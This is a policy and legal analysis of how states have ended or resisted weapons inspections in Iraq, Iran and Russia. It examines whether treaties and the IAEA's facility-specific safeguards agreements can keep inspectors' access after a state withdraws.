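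The law did not end all inspections. The IAEA returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August. On 9 September Grossi and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared site. Inspectors made ten visits to seven undamaged facilities in October and November. On 20 November the Board again called on Iran to cooperate, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. Even so, by late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once since the strikes. The thirteenth, a power plant in the early stages of construction, had no nuclear material. Iran did not let inspectors into any of the bombed facilities.

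The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, and the IAEA stopped its work again. Since then it has inspected only Bushehr, on 1–3 June and 12–15 September. In June, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), the two sides signed a memorandum setting out principles for ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead. Inspections had not resumed at the bombed sites by late November.

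The agency is most worried about Iran's enriched uranium. It estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent enriched, and most of the work needed to reach that level is already done at 60 percent. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that, if enriched further, the stock would be enough for ten weapons by an IAEA yardstick, and that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms of it remains at one site.

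The IAEA aims to check such material every month, but by November 2026 it had not done so for 17 months. Satellite images showed vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material, but the agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing. Satellites are better at detecting construction than at identifying such activity, as in North Korea. On 28 October Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no sign of repairs or rebuilding at the damaged installations (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026).

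The IAEA knows even less about a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran announced on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day but cancelled because of the bombing. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is, whether it works, or if it contains uranium. If Iran had followed the design rule it dropped in 2021, it would have had to send information when it decided to build the plant, and inspectors might have had a record of it before the war.

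On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The referral rested on the June 2025 non-compliance finding, which concerned the old uranium traces. The resolution also cited a June 2026 text requiring Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it.

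The referral is unlikely to lead to new penalties. Russia and China can veto any Security Council measure, and they joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). UN sanctions on Iran had already returned in September 2025 through snapback, which Iran does not recognise. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

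Iran treats access as something to bargain with. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would submit to verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, the Arms Control Association reports. In November Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was finally over. But Iran is already legally required to allow the inspections, and the IAEA has nothing to offer in return for them.

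### Iran's withdrawal bill

Iran is in breach now, but it could lawfully refuse inspections under the NPT by leaving the treaty. Its comprehensive agreement would lapse after three months' notice, although the Security Council resolutions reinstated in 2025 would still require cooperation. In late March 2026, lawmakers introduced an urgent bill that would take Iran out of the treaty, repeal the law that put the 2015 deal into effect, and endorse nuclear cooperation with friendly states, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. One supporter, Ebrahim Rezaei, argued that membership had not protected the country from attack. Another, Malek Shariati, cited Article X, which allows withdrawal over "extraordinary events". Iran would meet that test more easily than North Korea did, because it can point to air strikes on facilities that the IAEA was inspecting.

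Iran's bill to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has advanced slowly. Parliament must pass it and the Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, must approve it, according to The Indian Express' *Iranian politicians push for nuclear treaty exit* (2026). Its sponsors submitted it to parliament's Presiding Board in September, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026), this request carries more weight than the earlier calls, which had come mostly from members of parliament. Later that month the head of parliament's national security committee said that parliament could pass a law very quickly once the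 leadership had decided, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

Iran's leadership may prefer to leave the bill pending. Iran already keeps inspectors away from the material that matters most, so withdrawing would gain it little secrecy. It would also lose a threat it can use in negotiations and probably annoy Russia, which opposes withdrawal.

### Russia: a treaty between equals

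New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two sides exchanged full data on their forces twice a year and notified each other whenever a missile or bomber moved, changed status or left service. Inspectors checked the data by sampling. At a missile base, for example, they chose one missile, and the host opened its front section and let them count the covered warheads. The host could not know which missile they would choose, so it risked being caught if it lied about any of them.

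The United States and Russia halted New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, but data exchanges and notifications continued for almost three more years. When the United States tried to restart inspections in 2022, Russia objected that sanctions and closed airspace would stop its own inspectors from reaching America, which the United States denied. On 8 August 2022 Russia declared all its inspectable facilities temporarily exempt, relying on a provision for exceptional cases in the treaty's protocol. It then postponed a meeting of the commission that handled disputes under the treaty. In January 2023 the U.S. State Department found Russia in non-compliance for refusing both the inspections and the meeting.

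President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension. Russia argued that American hostility had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it had signed, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. No court or other body had the authority to settle the dispute.

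Russia stopped sending treaty data and notifications soon afterwards, so the last figures both sides exchanged describe their forces on 1 September 2022. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits and to keep announcing ballistic missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement requires. The United States published its own totals once more, in May 2023. In June it stopped sending notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It called these steps lawful countermeasures and said it would reverse them if Russia complied.

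These measures gave Russia only a weak reason to return, because it had presumably taken the loss of American data into account before it suspended its participation. The United States could still count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. In its report for 2023, the State Department could not confirm that Russia had kept to the warhead limit, although it did not believe Russia had gone far beyond it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without another inspection.

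### The cases compared

| | Legal basis of access | How access ended | What continued | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1997–2002 | Binding Security Council resolutions | Iraq barred Americans, then new inspections, then monitoring, and refused re-entry after air strikes | A yearly IAEA check of declared uranium | Condemnation, air strikes, a new inspectorate, then the threat of invasion |
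| Iran, 2021–2023 | The 2015 deal and a voluntary protocol; a comprehensive agreement | Iran ended the protocol, removed 27 cameras and barred experienced inspectors | Routine inspections of declared sites | Board resolutions and statements |
| Iran, since June 2025 | A comprehensive agreement; UN resolutions that Iran rejects | The IAEA left during air strikes, and Iran refused it entry to the bombed sites | Visits to undamaged sites until February 2026, then only to Bushehr | Return of UN sanctions, referral to the Security Council |
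| Russia, 2020–2026 | A treaty with the United States | Both sides paused, then Russia exempted its sites and suspended participation | Data and notifications until early 2023; launch notices under another agreement | A finding of non-compliance; the United States withheld its own data |

In Iraq, Russia and the more recent Iranian case, inspectors were already away when the host made the decisive refusal. The UN withdrew them from Iraq in 1998, the United States and Russia jointly paused their visits in 2020, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran in 2025. A rule against expelling inspectors would therefore not have covered these refusals. An agreement also needs to require the host to readmit inspectors, and to set a date when any interruption ends unless both sides extend it.

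A stronger legal basis did not bring better access. Iraq had the strictest obligations and obstructed inspectors from the start, whereas Russia allowed inspections for nine years under a treaty it could leave on three months' notice. Russia was receiving something it valued in return, while Iraq had reason to doubt that it would. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States would not support lifting sanctions even if Iraq met its obligations on weapons.

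### Do inspectors serve spies and bombers?

All three governments have said that inspectors collect information for people who want to attack them. There is good evidence that this was partly true in Iraq. UNSCOM relied on governments to lend it staff, equipment and intelligence, and the United States supplied a U-2 spy plane. To help their inspections, UNSCOM's own inspectors used radio scanners from 1996 to overhear Iraqi guards who were moving things out of their way. UNSCOM had also installed cameras at Iraqi sites and relay towers to transmit the pictures to Baghdad. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that the American technicians who built the towers had hidden antennas in them to intercept Iraqi military communications for American intelligence, without telling UNSCOM.

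Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, told Swedish radio in 2002 that the United States and other countries had pressed his inspectors for information outside their mandate, including on Saddam Hussein's movements. William Arkin, a military analyst, counted about half of the 100 targets in the December 1998 strikes as parts of the regime's security and command system, and only 13 as linked to banned weapons. He argued in the Washington Post that UNSCOM's work had helped the planners find the targets. He inferred this from the target list, so it is weaker evidence than the account of the antennas.

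Espionage does not explain most of what Iraq did. Its soldiers fired warning shots in 1991, years before the reported eavesdropping, and it hid a biological weapons programme until 1995. But the disclosures made Iraq's complaint credible and helped to end UNSCOM.

Iran makes a similar argument about the IAEA. In November 2026, its mission in Vienna claimed that attackers could use inspectors' information to choose targets, according to *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial that rejects the claim. Gharibabadi suggested that the agency wanted to see how well American weapons had worked, La Nouvelle Tribune reports. Iran also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked for assurances that nobody would misuse what inspectors learned, according to the Los Angeles Times'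 *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said blaming Iran for the interruption would reverse cause and effect.

The Western governments reply that the obstacle is political. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) quotes a joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany that there is "no current technical reason" for keeping inspectors out. The IAEA told Iran in February 2026 that cooperation could not depend on the end of "perceived threats", but offered to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns. It has also acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. On the first day of the strikes, Grossi recalled resolutions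 of the agency's members that treat armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of international law.

Iran's concern is reasonable on one point. An inspector's report on where the enriched uranium is, and whether it survived, would give the United States and Israel the information they need before striking again. The United States would get this information without a leak, because it sits on the Board to which the IAEA reports. Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to both attackers, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. The public evidence for that accusation is much weaker than the evidence about UNSCOM.

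The argument does not justify everything Iran has withheld. Najafi told the Board in September that safe access was "materially impossible", yet inspectors visited Bushehr in June, after attacks had damaged a building 350 metres from its reactor. Danger to inspectors also cannot explain why Iran has sent no written report on the damaged facilities. It is also unclear whether secrecy makes Iran safer. Openness did not protect the safeguarded sites that were struck in June 2025, but a missing stock of near-weapons-grade uranium gives Iran's enemies a reason to attack again.

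Putin raised the same objection when he suspended New START. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian nuclear bomber base in December 2022, and he claimed that Western specialists had helped guide them. He called it absurd for NATO countries to now ask to inspect such bases. The United States already knew where the bases were from treaty data and satellites, so a visit would have added little to a target list. Still, few governments would readily admit inspectors from a country that was arming their enemy.

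Some changes can reduce the risk without ending inspections. The Security Council made UNMOVIC's inspectors UN employees, whereas most of UNSCOM's had been on loan from governments. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, insisted that inspectors should receive intelligence but not supply it. In February 2026, the IAEA offered to start with the design of the enrichment plant that Iran had announced in June 2025, examining it at offices in Tehran without sending anyone to the site. In November it proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Arab News. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reported that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes.

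## Can a state legally give up its right to expel inspectors?

Yes, under the general law of treaties, a state can promise to admit inspectors, for a fixed period or indefinitely, and give up the option of ending that promise on its own. States have made comparable promises about human rights and claims by foreign investors. However, most arms control treaties let each party leave on a few months' notice, and the inspectors' rights usually end when it leaves.

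The main rules on leaving a treaty are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it. Lawyers nevertheless treat its central rules on exit as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

### How a state can leave a treaty

Under Article 54, a party can leave a treaty as its terms provide, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 57 applies the same rule to suspension. The parties to an inspection agreement can therefore always end it by unanimous consent, even if no party can withdraw unilaterally.

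Under Article 56, a party cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice.

The Convention also recognises some grounds for ending or suspending a treaty that do not depend on the treaty's text. A host that wants to expel inspectors could try to invoke any of them.

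Another party's material breach is one ground for suspending or terminating a treaty under Article 60. In a treaty between two states, the victim can do either. In a larger treaty, the victim can usually only suspend, and only towards the offender. But if one state's breach radically changes the position of every party, any innocent party can suspend the treaty for itself. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, because one state's secret weapons threaten all the others. A single breach could therefore give every other party a lawful reason to stop inspections. Drafters can prevent this by writing that inspections continue whatever another party has done, because a treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60.

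Article 61 lets a state withdraw from a treaty that has become impossible to perform because something indispensable to it has permanently disappeared. A temporary obstacle justifies only suspension. Iran claims that inspectors cannot safely visit the bombed sites, but even if true, this would excuse Iran from admitting them only while the danger lasted. Iran would still have to account for its enriched uranium, which nobody has shown to be destroyed.

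Changed circumstances, under Article 62, are the hardest ground to establish. The change must be fundamental and unforeseen, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the duties still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. Russia made an argument of this kind when it suspended New START in 2023. Although relations with the United States had changed, Russia's duties had not, since a Russian base would still have had to open the same missiles to the same kind of count as in 2011.

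Courts rarely accept these pleas. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. It dismissed every argument Hungary made, including impossibility, changed circumstances and breach.

### What remains after a party leaves

Under Article 70, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it, but any right or legal situation that performance has already created remains intact. Inspectors could keep the samples and records they had lawfully collected, and the state would still be responsible for breaches it committed as a member. Without a survival clause, the inspectors could not insist on another visit.

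Suspension leaves more obligations in place. Under Article 72, parties must refrain during a suspension from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. A host that lawfully suspended inspections could turn inspectors away, but destroying seals or erasing recordings would probably break this rule, because inspectors could not later reconstruct what had happened. An inspection agreement could explicitly require the host to preserve the equipment and its data throughout any suspension.

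Article 68 of the Convention allows a state to revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but has no provision for pausing a notice and resuming it later. North Korea claimed to have paused its notice of withdrawal from the NPT in 1993 and resumed it in 2003.

### Exit clauses and their judges

| Treaty | Notice | Reasons | Who receives the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | One year | None | The depositary governments |
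| NPT, 1968 | Three months | Extraordinary events that jeopardised "supreme interests" | All parties and the Security Council |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Six months | As in the NPT | The other party |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 90 days | As in the NPT | All parties, the treaty's Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council |

The Outer Space Treaty has the longest notice period and does not require a state to explain its withdrawal. It also gives parties a reciprocal right to inspect one another's stations on the Moon, but nobody has built one, so the right is untested. The chemical weapons treaty is the most intrusive of the four but requires only 90 days' notice. A state that withdraws from it must still obey other rules of international law, particularly the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons but does not provide for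 inspectors.

A longer notice period is useful only if inspectors can keep working during it. A year's notice would give them time to take a final inventory and give other governments time to negotiate, but a state that had already shut inspectors out would have a year to work unobserved.

The NPT and the chemical weapons treaty require a withdrawing state to give reasons, but neither names anyone to rule on them. Bunn and Timerbaev would leave that to the other parties and the Security Council, but the history they recount gives some support to the view that the withdrawing state judges for itself. The NPT's withdrawal clause was modeled on the one in the test-ban treaty. A British and American draft of that earlier clause, from 1962, listed specific grounds for leaving, such as another party's violation, and let a state that wanted to leave call a conference of the parties to "assess the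 significance of the situation". Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko wanted a general right to withdraw based on national sovereignty. The negotiators dropped both the list and the conference, and chose the words "if it decides" over this more objective test.

Bunn and Timerbaev also quote Egypt, which told the Geneva negotiators that withdrawal should "not be a matter of absolute discretionary power". But their footnote dates the remark to March 1966, well before the superpowers presented the clause that Egypt was supposedly endorsing. The remark is therefore better evidence of what Egypt wanted than of what the other parties accepted.

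The Vienna Convention does little to resolve disputes over whether a state has good reasons for leaving a treaty. A state that relies on breach, impossibility or changed circumstances must notify the other parties and normally wait three months. If one of them objects, they must look for a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, any party can ask for a conciliation commission, but its report is not binding. An inspection agreement that requires good reasons for leaving therefore needs to name a court or panel with power to rule on them, and to keep inspectors in place until it has ruled.

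### North Korea and the covenant with no exit

In 1997 North Korea tested the rule on treaties without an exit clause by announcing its withdrawal from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the UN's two main human rights treaties, which it had joined in 1981. On 21 August a UN human rights sub-commission criticised its record and asked it to submit an overdue report. Two days later its foreign minister wrote to the UN Secretary-General to announce the withdrawal. He called it self-defence and claimed that no international rule or procedure could restrict it.

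The UN's legal answer, dated 23 September and reproduced in the United Nations' *Notification de la Republique populaire democratique de Coree* (1997), applied the rules of the Vienna Convention. North Korea was not a party to the Convention, which in any case did not apply to a treaty of 1966, but the UN's lawyers treated its rules as customary law. Because the covenant had no exit clause, they looked for evidence that its negotiators had meant to allow exit, and found evidence of the opposite. The negotiators had let states withdraw from an optional procedure within the covenant and from a separate protocol on individual complaints drafted alongside it. A treaty against racial discrimination, adopted a year earlier, also had an exit clause. The omission from the covenant was therefore presumably deliberate.

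The lawyers also did not think that the nature of a human rights treaty implied a right to leave. They rejected the argument that circumstances had changed, because the sub-commission was not part of the covenant's system and its criticism had not altered North Korea's duties. North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed.

The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, reached the same conclusion on 29 October. Its *General Comment 26 (61)* added that the covenant's rights belong to the people living in a state's territory, so a government cannot take them away by leaving. On 23 October, Jamaica had announced that it would leave the protocol on individual complaints (United Nations, 1997), which it could do because the protocol, unlike the covenant, has an exit clause.

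The Netherlands, a democracy, had already accepted the same limit. Evatt (1998), in *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*, reports that the Dutch government considered leaving the covenant after two decisions that would have forced changes to its social security laws, but dropped the idea after receiving legal advice that it could not leave.

North Korea did not formally reverse its notice, but it resumed reporting in late 1999 before stopping again. According to 38 North's *Scrutinizing North Korea's Record on Civil and Political Rights* (2021), the country had not engaged with the Committee since 2002, and its next report had been overdue since January 2004. The legal ruling kept North Korea a party and let the Committee continue examining its record without its help, but it could not make the government write a report.

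The precedent may not carry over to inspections. The Committee reasoned that human rights are permanent and belong to individuals, and neither argument fits an agreement about missile bases or computer centres. The British diplomat who introduced the relevant wording of Article 56 said that it would let states leave treaties that were "intrinsically temporary in character". A host could argue that an arms control agreement is temporary in this sense. Drafters who want to prevent withdrawal should prohibit it expressly instead of only omitting a withdrawal clause.

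### Consent that a state cannot take back

Governments have accepted a more explicit restriction to attract foreign investment. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, administers arbitration between states and foreign investors. Article 25 of its founding convention, printed in ICSID's *Jurisdiction of the Centre*, provides that once both sides have consented to arbitration, "no party may withdraw its consent unilaterally". A state can leave the convention on six months' notice without giving reasons, but under Article 72 its departure does not affect rights or duties arising from consent given before the World Bank received the notice.

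Honduras used the exit clause in 2024. ICSID (2024) announced that it had received the notice on 24 February and that the withdrawal would take effect on 25 August. In *Honduras Denounces the ICSID Convention* (2024), the law firm HSF Kramer advised that withdrawal would not end the cases already under way. These included a claim for $10.8 billion over the repeal of a law on semi-autonomous "charter cities". A new president signed the convention again in March 2026, and ICSID (2026) said it would bind Honduras again from 16 August.

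The protection depends on when consent becomes complete. In most modern cases the state gives its consent in an investment treaty or a national law. Schreuer (2010), in *Denunciation of the ICSID Convention and Consent to Arbitration*, argues that this is only an offer, which becomes irrevocable when an investor accepts it in writing. On that view, Article 72 does not protect an investor who has not accepted the offer before the state gives notice of denunciation. Bolivia left ICSID in 2007, and Schreuer had written an expert opinion on its behalf in a case against it. Other lawyers have read the articles differently. His distinction is still useful for inspections. North Korea's 2007 invitation to the IAEA worked much like a standing offer, and North Korea treated it as revocable. An inspectorate would be safer if, before its first visit, it accepted the host's consent in a signed agreement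 that specified the sites and the duration.

Many investment treaties also have survival clauses, which keep protecting existing investments after a state leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty's clause lasts 20 years. Italy's withdrawal from that treaty took effect in January 2016, but Rockhopper, a British oil company, still brought a claim against it in 2017. States can cancel such clauses if they all agree. In 2020 most members of the European Union ended their investment treaties with one another, including the survival clauses.

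These promises hold up better than a promise to admit inspectors would, partly because they can be enforced from outside the state. Arbitrators can meet in another country, hear the case without the state and order it to pay, and the winner can then pursue the state's assets abroad. Inspectors have to enter the site itself, and the state can physically keep them out.

### Orders from the Security Council

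Only the Security Council, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, can require a state to accept inspectors without its agreement. If the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can impose duties on any UN member, and the Charter gives those duties priority over the member's other treaties. A state cannot escape them by leaving the NPT. Inspectors in Iraq had this legal basis throughout the 1990s.

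In *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) say that when North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, the Security Council could have ordered it to undo its violations, stop hiding its activities from the IAEA, give up equipment meant for weapons, or stay in the treaty at least until the dispute was over. They also argue that the Council's power did not lapse with the three-month notice period, because it comes from the threat to peace and has no deadline. In 1992 the leaders of the Council's member states had already declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction to be such a threat.

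The Council issued none of these orders because China opposed them. A binding decision needs votes from nine of the fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent members. The Council will therefore never impose inspectors on those five, which are also the states the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. It is also unlikely to impose them on a state that one of the five protects.

But the veto can also preserve inspectors' rights. If the Council has ordered a host to grant access and set no end date, the host stays bound until the Council decides otherwise, and any permanent member can block that decision. Supporters of an inspection regime therefore have reason to seek an open-ended resolution at the start, while the permanent members agree, because they probably will not agree during a crisis.

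### The sovereignty objection

Governments have often argued that no state can sign away its power to protect itself. The NPT describes withdrawal as something a party does "in exercising its national sovereignty", and Gromyko said in 1963 that any country could drop treaty duties that had come to conflict with its supreme interests. Nobody can foresee every danger, and a government that could not respond to one would fail its citizens. A democratic version of the argument is that today's ministers bind successors whom voters may elect to do the opposite. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that when Honduras rejoined, civil society and Indigenous groups objected that the system puts foreign capital above collective rights and territorial sovereignty.

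In 1923, in a case about access, the Permanent Court of International Justice rejected the general objection that a sovereign state cannot bind itself. Germany had refused in March 1921 to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep the canal open. Germany pleaded its rights as a neutral, but the court ruled against it, holding that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". A state that could not bind itself would have less power than other states, because nobody could rely on its promises. Evatt records that Christine Chanet, the Human Rights Committee's chair, made a similar point in 1997 when she objected that North Korea was renouncing commitments "undertaken of its own full accord".

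This reply depends on the state having validly consented. Germany had signed at Versailles as a defeated power. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is now void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. If a government granted a permanent right of inspection under pressure from illegal bombing, the agreement could be challenged from the day it was signed.

The reply also does not fully address the worry about unforeseen danger. A narrower promise would come closer. The host could keep its right to leave the treaty's limits, and so to build whatever it thought it needed, but accept inspectors for a fixed number of years afterwards. Losing some secrecy in this way is a smaller sacrifice than the NPT's negotiators had in mind when they insisted on a right to withdraw, although a government preparing for war might value that secrecy most of all.

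### What changes when expulsion is a breach

If a state lawfully leaves an agreement and sends the inspectors home, other governments can protest, cut aid or withdraw favours, but they have no legal claim to access. If the duty to admit inspectors is still in force, the host must end the breach and repair the damage. The states it has injured can also take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful, such as not carrying out their own obligations under a treaty. These must be proportionate and must stop when the host complies.

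Damages may be a poor substitute for entry, because they cannot recover a year of records that inspectors have missed. The *Wimbledon*'s operators received money for the delay, but the ship had already taken the longer route through the Danish straits by the time the court ruled.

Still, a continuing duty simplifies the dispute. When a state invokes its supreme interests, other governments have to argue about its motives, usually within three months and without a judge. Under a survival clause, they only need to show that inspectors asked to enter on a certain date and the host refused. A treaty can attach automatic penalties to such a refusal because the inspectors can certify it.

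## Can nuclear safeguards be made to survive withdrawal from the treaty?

Yes, the IAEA already has a type of agreement that can survive withdrawal. A state can sign a facility-specific agreement alongside its comprehensive one, and inspectors keep their rights under the facility-specific agreement if the state leaves the NPT. Since at least 2006, Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, has urged governments to make this a rule. Governments have often endorsed the aim but have made few binding commitments.

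### How each agreement ends

Under paragraph 26 of INFCIRC/153, a comprehensive safeguards agreement stays in force "as long as the State is party to" the NPT. Goldschmidt (2008), in *Strengthening the Non-proliferation Regime*, called this one of the model's greatest weaknesses, because the text does not cover what happens to material and equipment after withdrawal. Once its three months' notice expires, a state can start making weapons material in a plant that inspectors visited the day before, without breaking the NPT or its safeguards agreement.

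Access under a facility-specific safeguards agreement is non-revocable. Goldschmidt (2015), in *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close the Next NPT Loophole*, lists the ways such an agreement can end: the state returns everything it received under the agreement, the state transfers it to another state, or the items become either useless for any nuclear work relevant to safeguards or practically impossible to recover. Material that the state produces under the agreement also stays under safeguards until the IAEA determines that safeguards can end, according to Goldschmidt (2006), in *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*.

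A state can have both a comprehensive and a facility-specific safeguards agreement for the same plant without being inspected twice. While the comprehensive agreement is in force, the facility-specific one is dormant and the IAEA inspects under the comprehensive rules. If the comprehensive agreement lapses, the dormant one takes effect. North Korea's 1977 agreement was dormant in this way, but the dispute over the country's withdrawal left it unclear whether the agreement had taken effect again. Under the 2008 version of Goldschmidt's proposal, the dormant agreement would take effect if the state withdrew or if the comprehensive agreement became inoperative "for whatever reason", so inspectors could claim access without first settling the state's treaty status.

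The revived agreement would still be narrower than the one it replaced. It covers named facilities and material, and gives inspectors no general right to search for a hidden plant. They would have that right only if the state also kept an additional protocol in force.

### Signing before the equipment arrives

Goldschmidt's first proposal would require a state to have a facility-specific agreement in force with the IAEA before it received any equipment, technology or expertise for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. A state has a reason to sign while it is trying to buy a plant, but none once it is about to leave the NPT.

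Goldschmidt would start with enrichment plants and plants that handle plutonium in bulk, and ask countries that already have such plants to sign permanent safeguards agreements too. In 2015 he expected Germany, Japan and the Netherlands to be the easiest to persuade, followed by Argentina and Brazil. If all five had signed, Iran would have been the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT with such plants and no permanent safeguards on them.

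The five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which of their facilities to offer for inspection. Goldschmidt asked them to accept permanent agreements covering any enrichment or reprocessing plants they offer. The IAEA would gain the right, but not the duty, to check that the enrichment plants made no highly enriched uranium. It could also follow separated plutonium until the operator had turned it into reactor fuel or prepared it for disposal as waste.

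In March 2014, Goldschmidt privately recommended to senior U.S. State Department officials that the nuclear deal they were negotiating with Iran should require a facility-specific agreement for every Iranian nuclear facility, but the deal did not include this requirement (Goldschmidt 2018, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*). If it had, and Iran had signed the agreements, the bill to take Iran out of the NPT would be less of a threat, because leaving would not end the IAEA's rights at those facilities.

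### A standing Security Council resolution

Under the second proposal, the UN Security Council would decide in advance what happens when any state breaks its safeguards agreement or leaves the NPT. Goldschmidt thinks members would agree more easily before they know which state the decision will affect.

His 2006 version was a single binding resolution with three consequences that would follow automatically once the IAEA found a state in non-compliance:

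1. Inspectors could go anywhere, see any data and question anyone they needed to, until the IAEA concluded that the state had declared everything.
2. The state would have 60 days to conclude a facility-specific agreement for all its nuclear facilities.
3. It would suspend sensitive fuel-cycle work, such as enrichment, for ten years, and the Council could extend the suspension.

The wider access was a response to Iran. In September 2005 the IAEA said it needed to speak to individuals and see purchasing records, dual-use equipment and some military workshops. Neither Iran's comprehensive agreement nor an additional protocol required this access. The IAEA's Board urged Iran to agree, but its resolutions do not bind states, and the UN Security Council did not adopt a binding one until December 2006.

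By 2018 Goldschmidt had divided the plan into two resolutions. Under the one on non-compliance, the Council would adopt a further resolution on a particular state whenever the IAEA asked for it. The state would have to sign facility-specific agreements, suspend all fuel-cycle work until the IAEA was satisfied, and grant wider access, including managed access to military sites. If the Director General could not report within 60 days that the state was complying, the Council would meet at once to decide how severe sanctions should be and adopt them.

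The resolution on withdrawal would treat any notice of leaving the NPT as a threat to international peace, which would allow the Security Council to impose binding measures. The Council would meet immediately and choose measures that applied from the day the withdrawal took effect. Each of the five permanent members would also declare that it did not intend to veto sanctions that it alone opposed. This would be a political promise, and the members would keep their legal right to veto.

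The 2006 version would have been harder to block. Once the Council had adopted it, a finding by the IAEA's Board would have triggered it. No state has a veto on the Board, and Russia and China lost the vote on Iran there in September 2026. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, so Iran would have had to sign facility-specific agreements by 11 August. The 2018 version needs a new Council vote at each stage, and the promise on vetoes would help only against a lone objector. That promise might have put pressure on China over North Korea in 2003, but it would not stop Russia and China from protecting Iran together.

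Goldschmidt has also changed his mind about which withdrawals should count as a threat to peace. In 2008 he included only withdrawal by a state already found in non-compliance. The IAEA would then have supervised the removal of everything the state had received, or made with outside help, under its comprehensive agreement. In 2018 he included every withdrawal. In *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal*, Goldschmidt (2020) accepted that nobody can deny a state's right to leave, and argued for dissuading states from using it. He offered the Council both options that year, according to *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* by Christopher Ford, the U.S. assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation until January 2021.

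### What governments have adopted

The broadest official proposal was the European Union's *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005), a working paper for that year's NPT review conference. It proposed that all nuclear material, equipment, technology and facilities developed for peaceful purposes, including anything the state had built itself, should remain in peaceful use and under safeguards after the state left. Items from abroad would be frozen, and then dismantled or returned under IAEA control. The EU was more cautious about how to continue inspections, asking the conference only to examine whether the IAEA could apply safeguards, and parts of the additional protocol, indefinitely.

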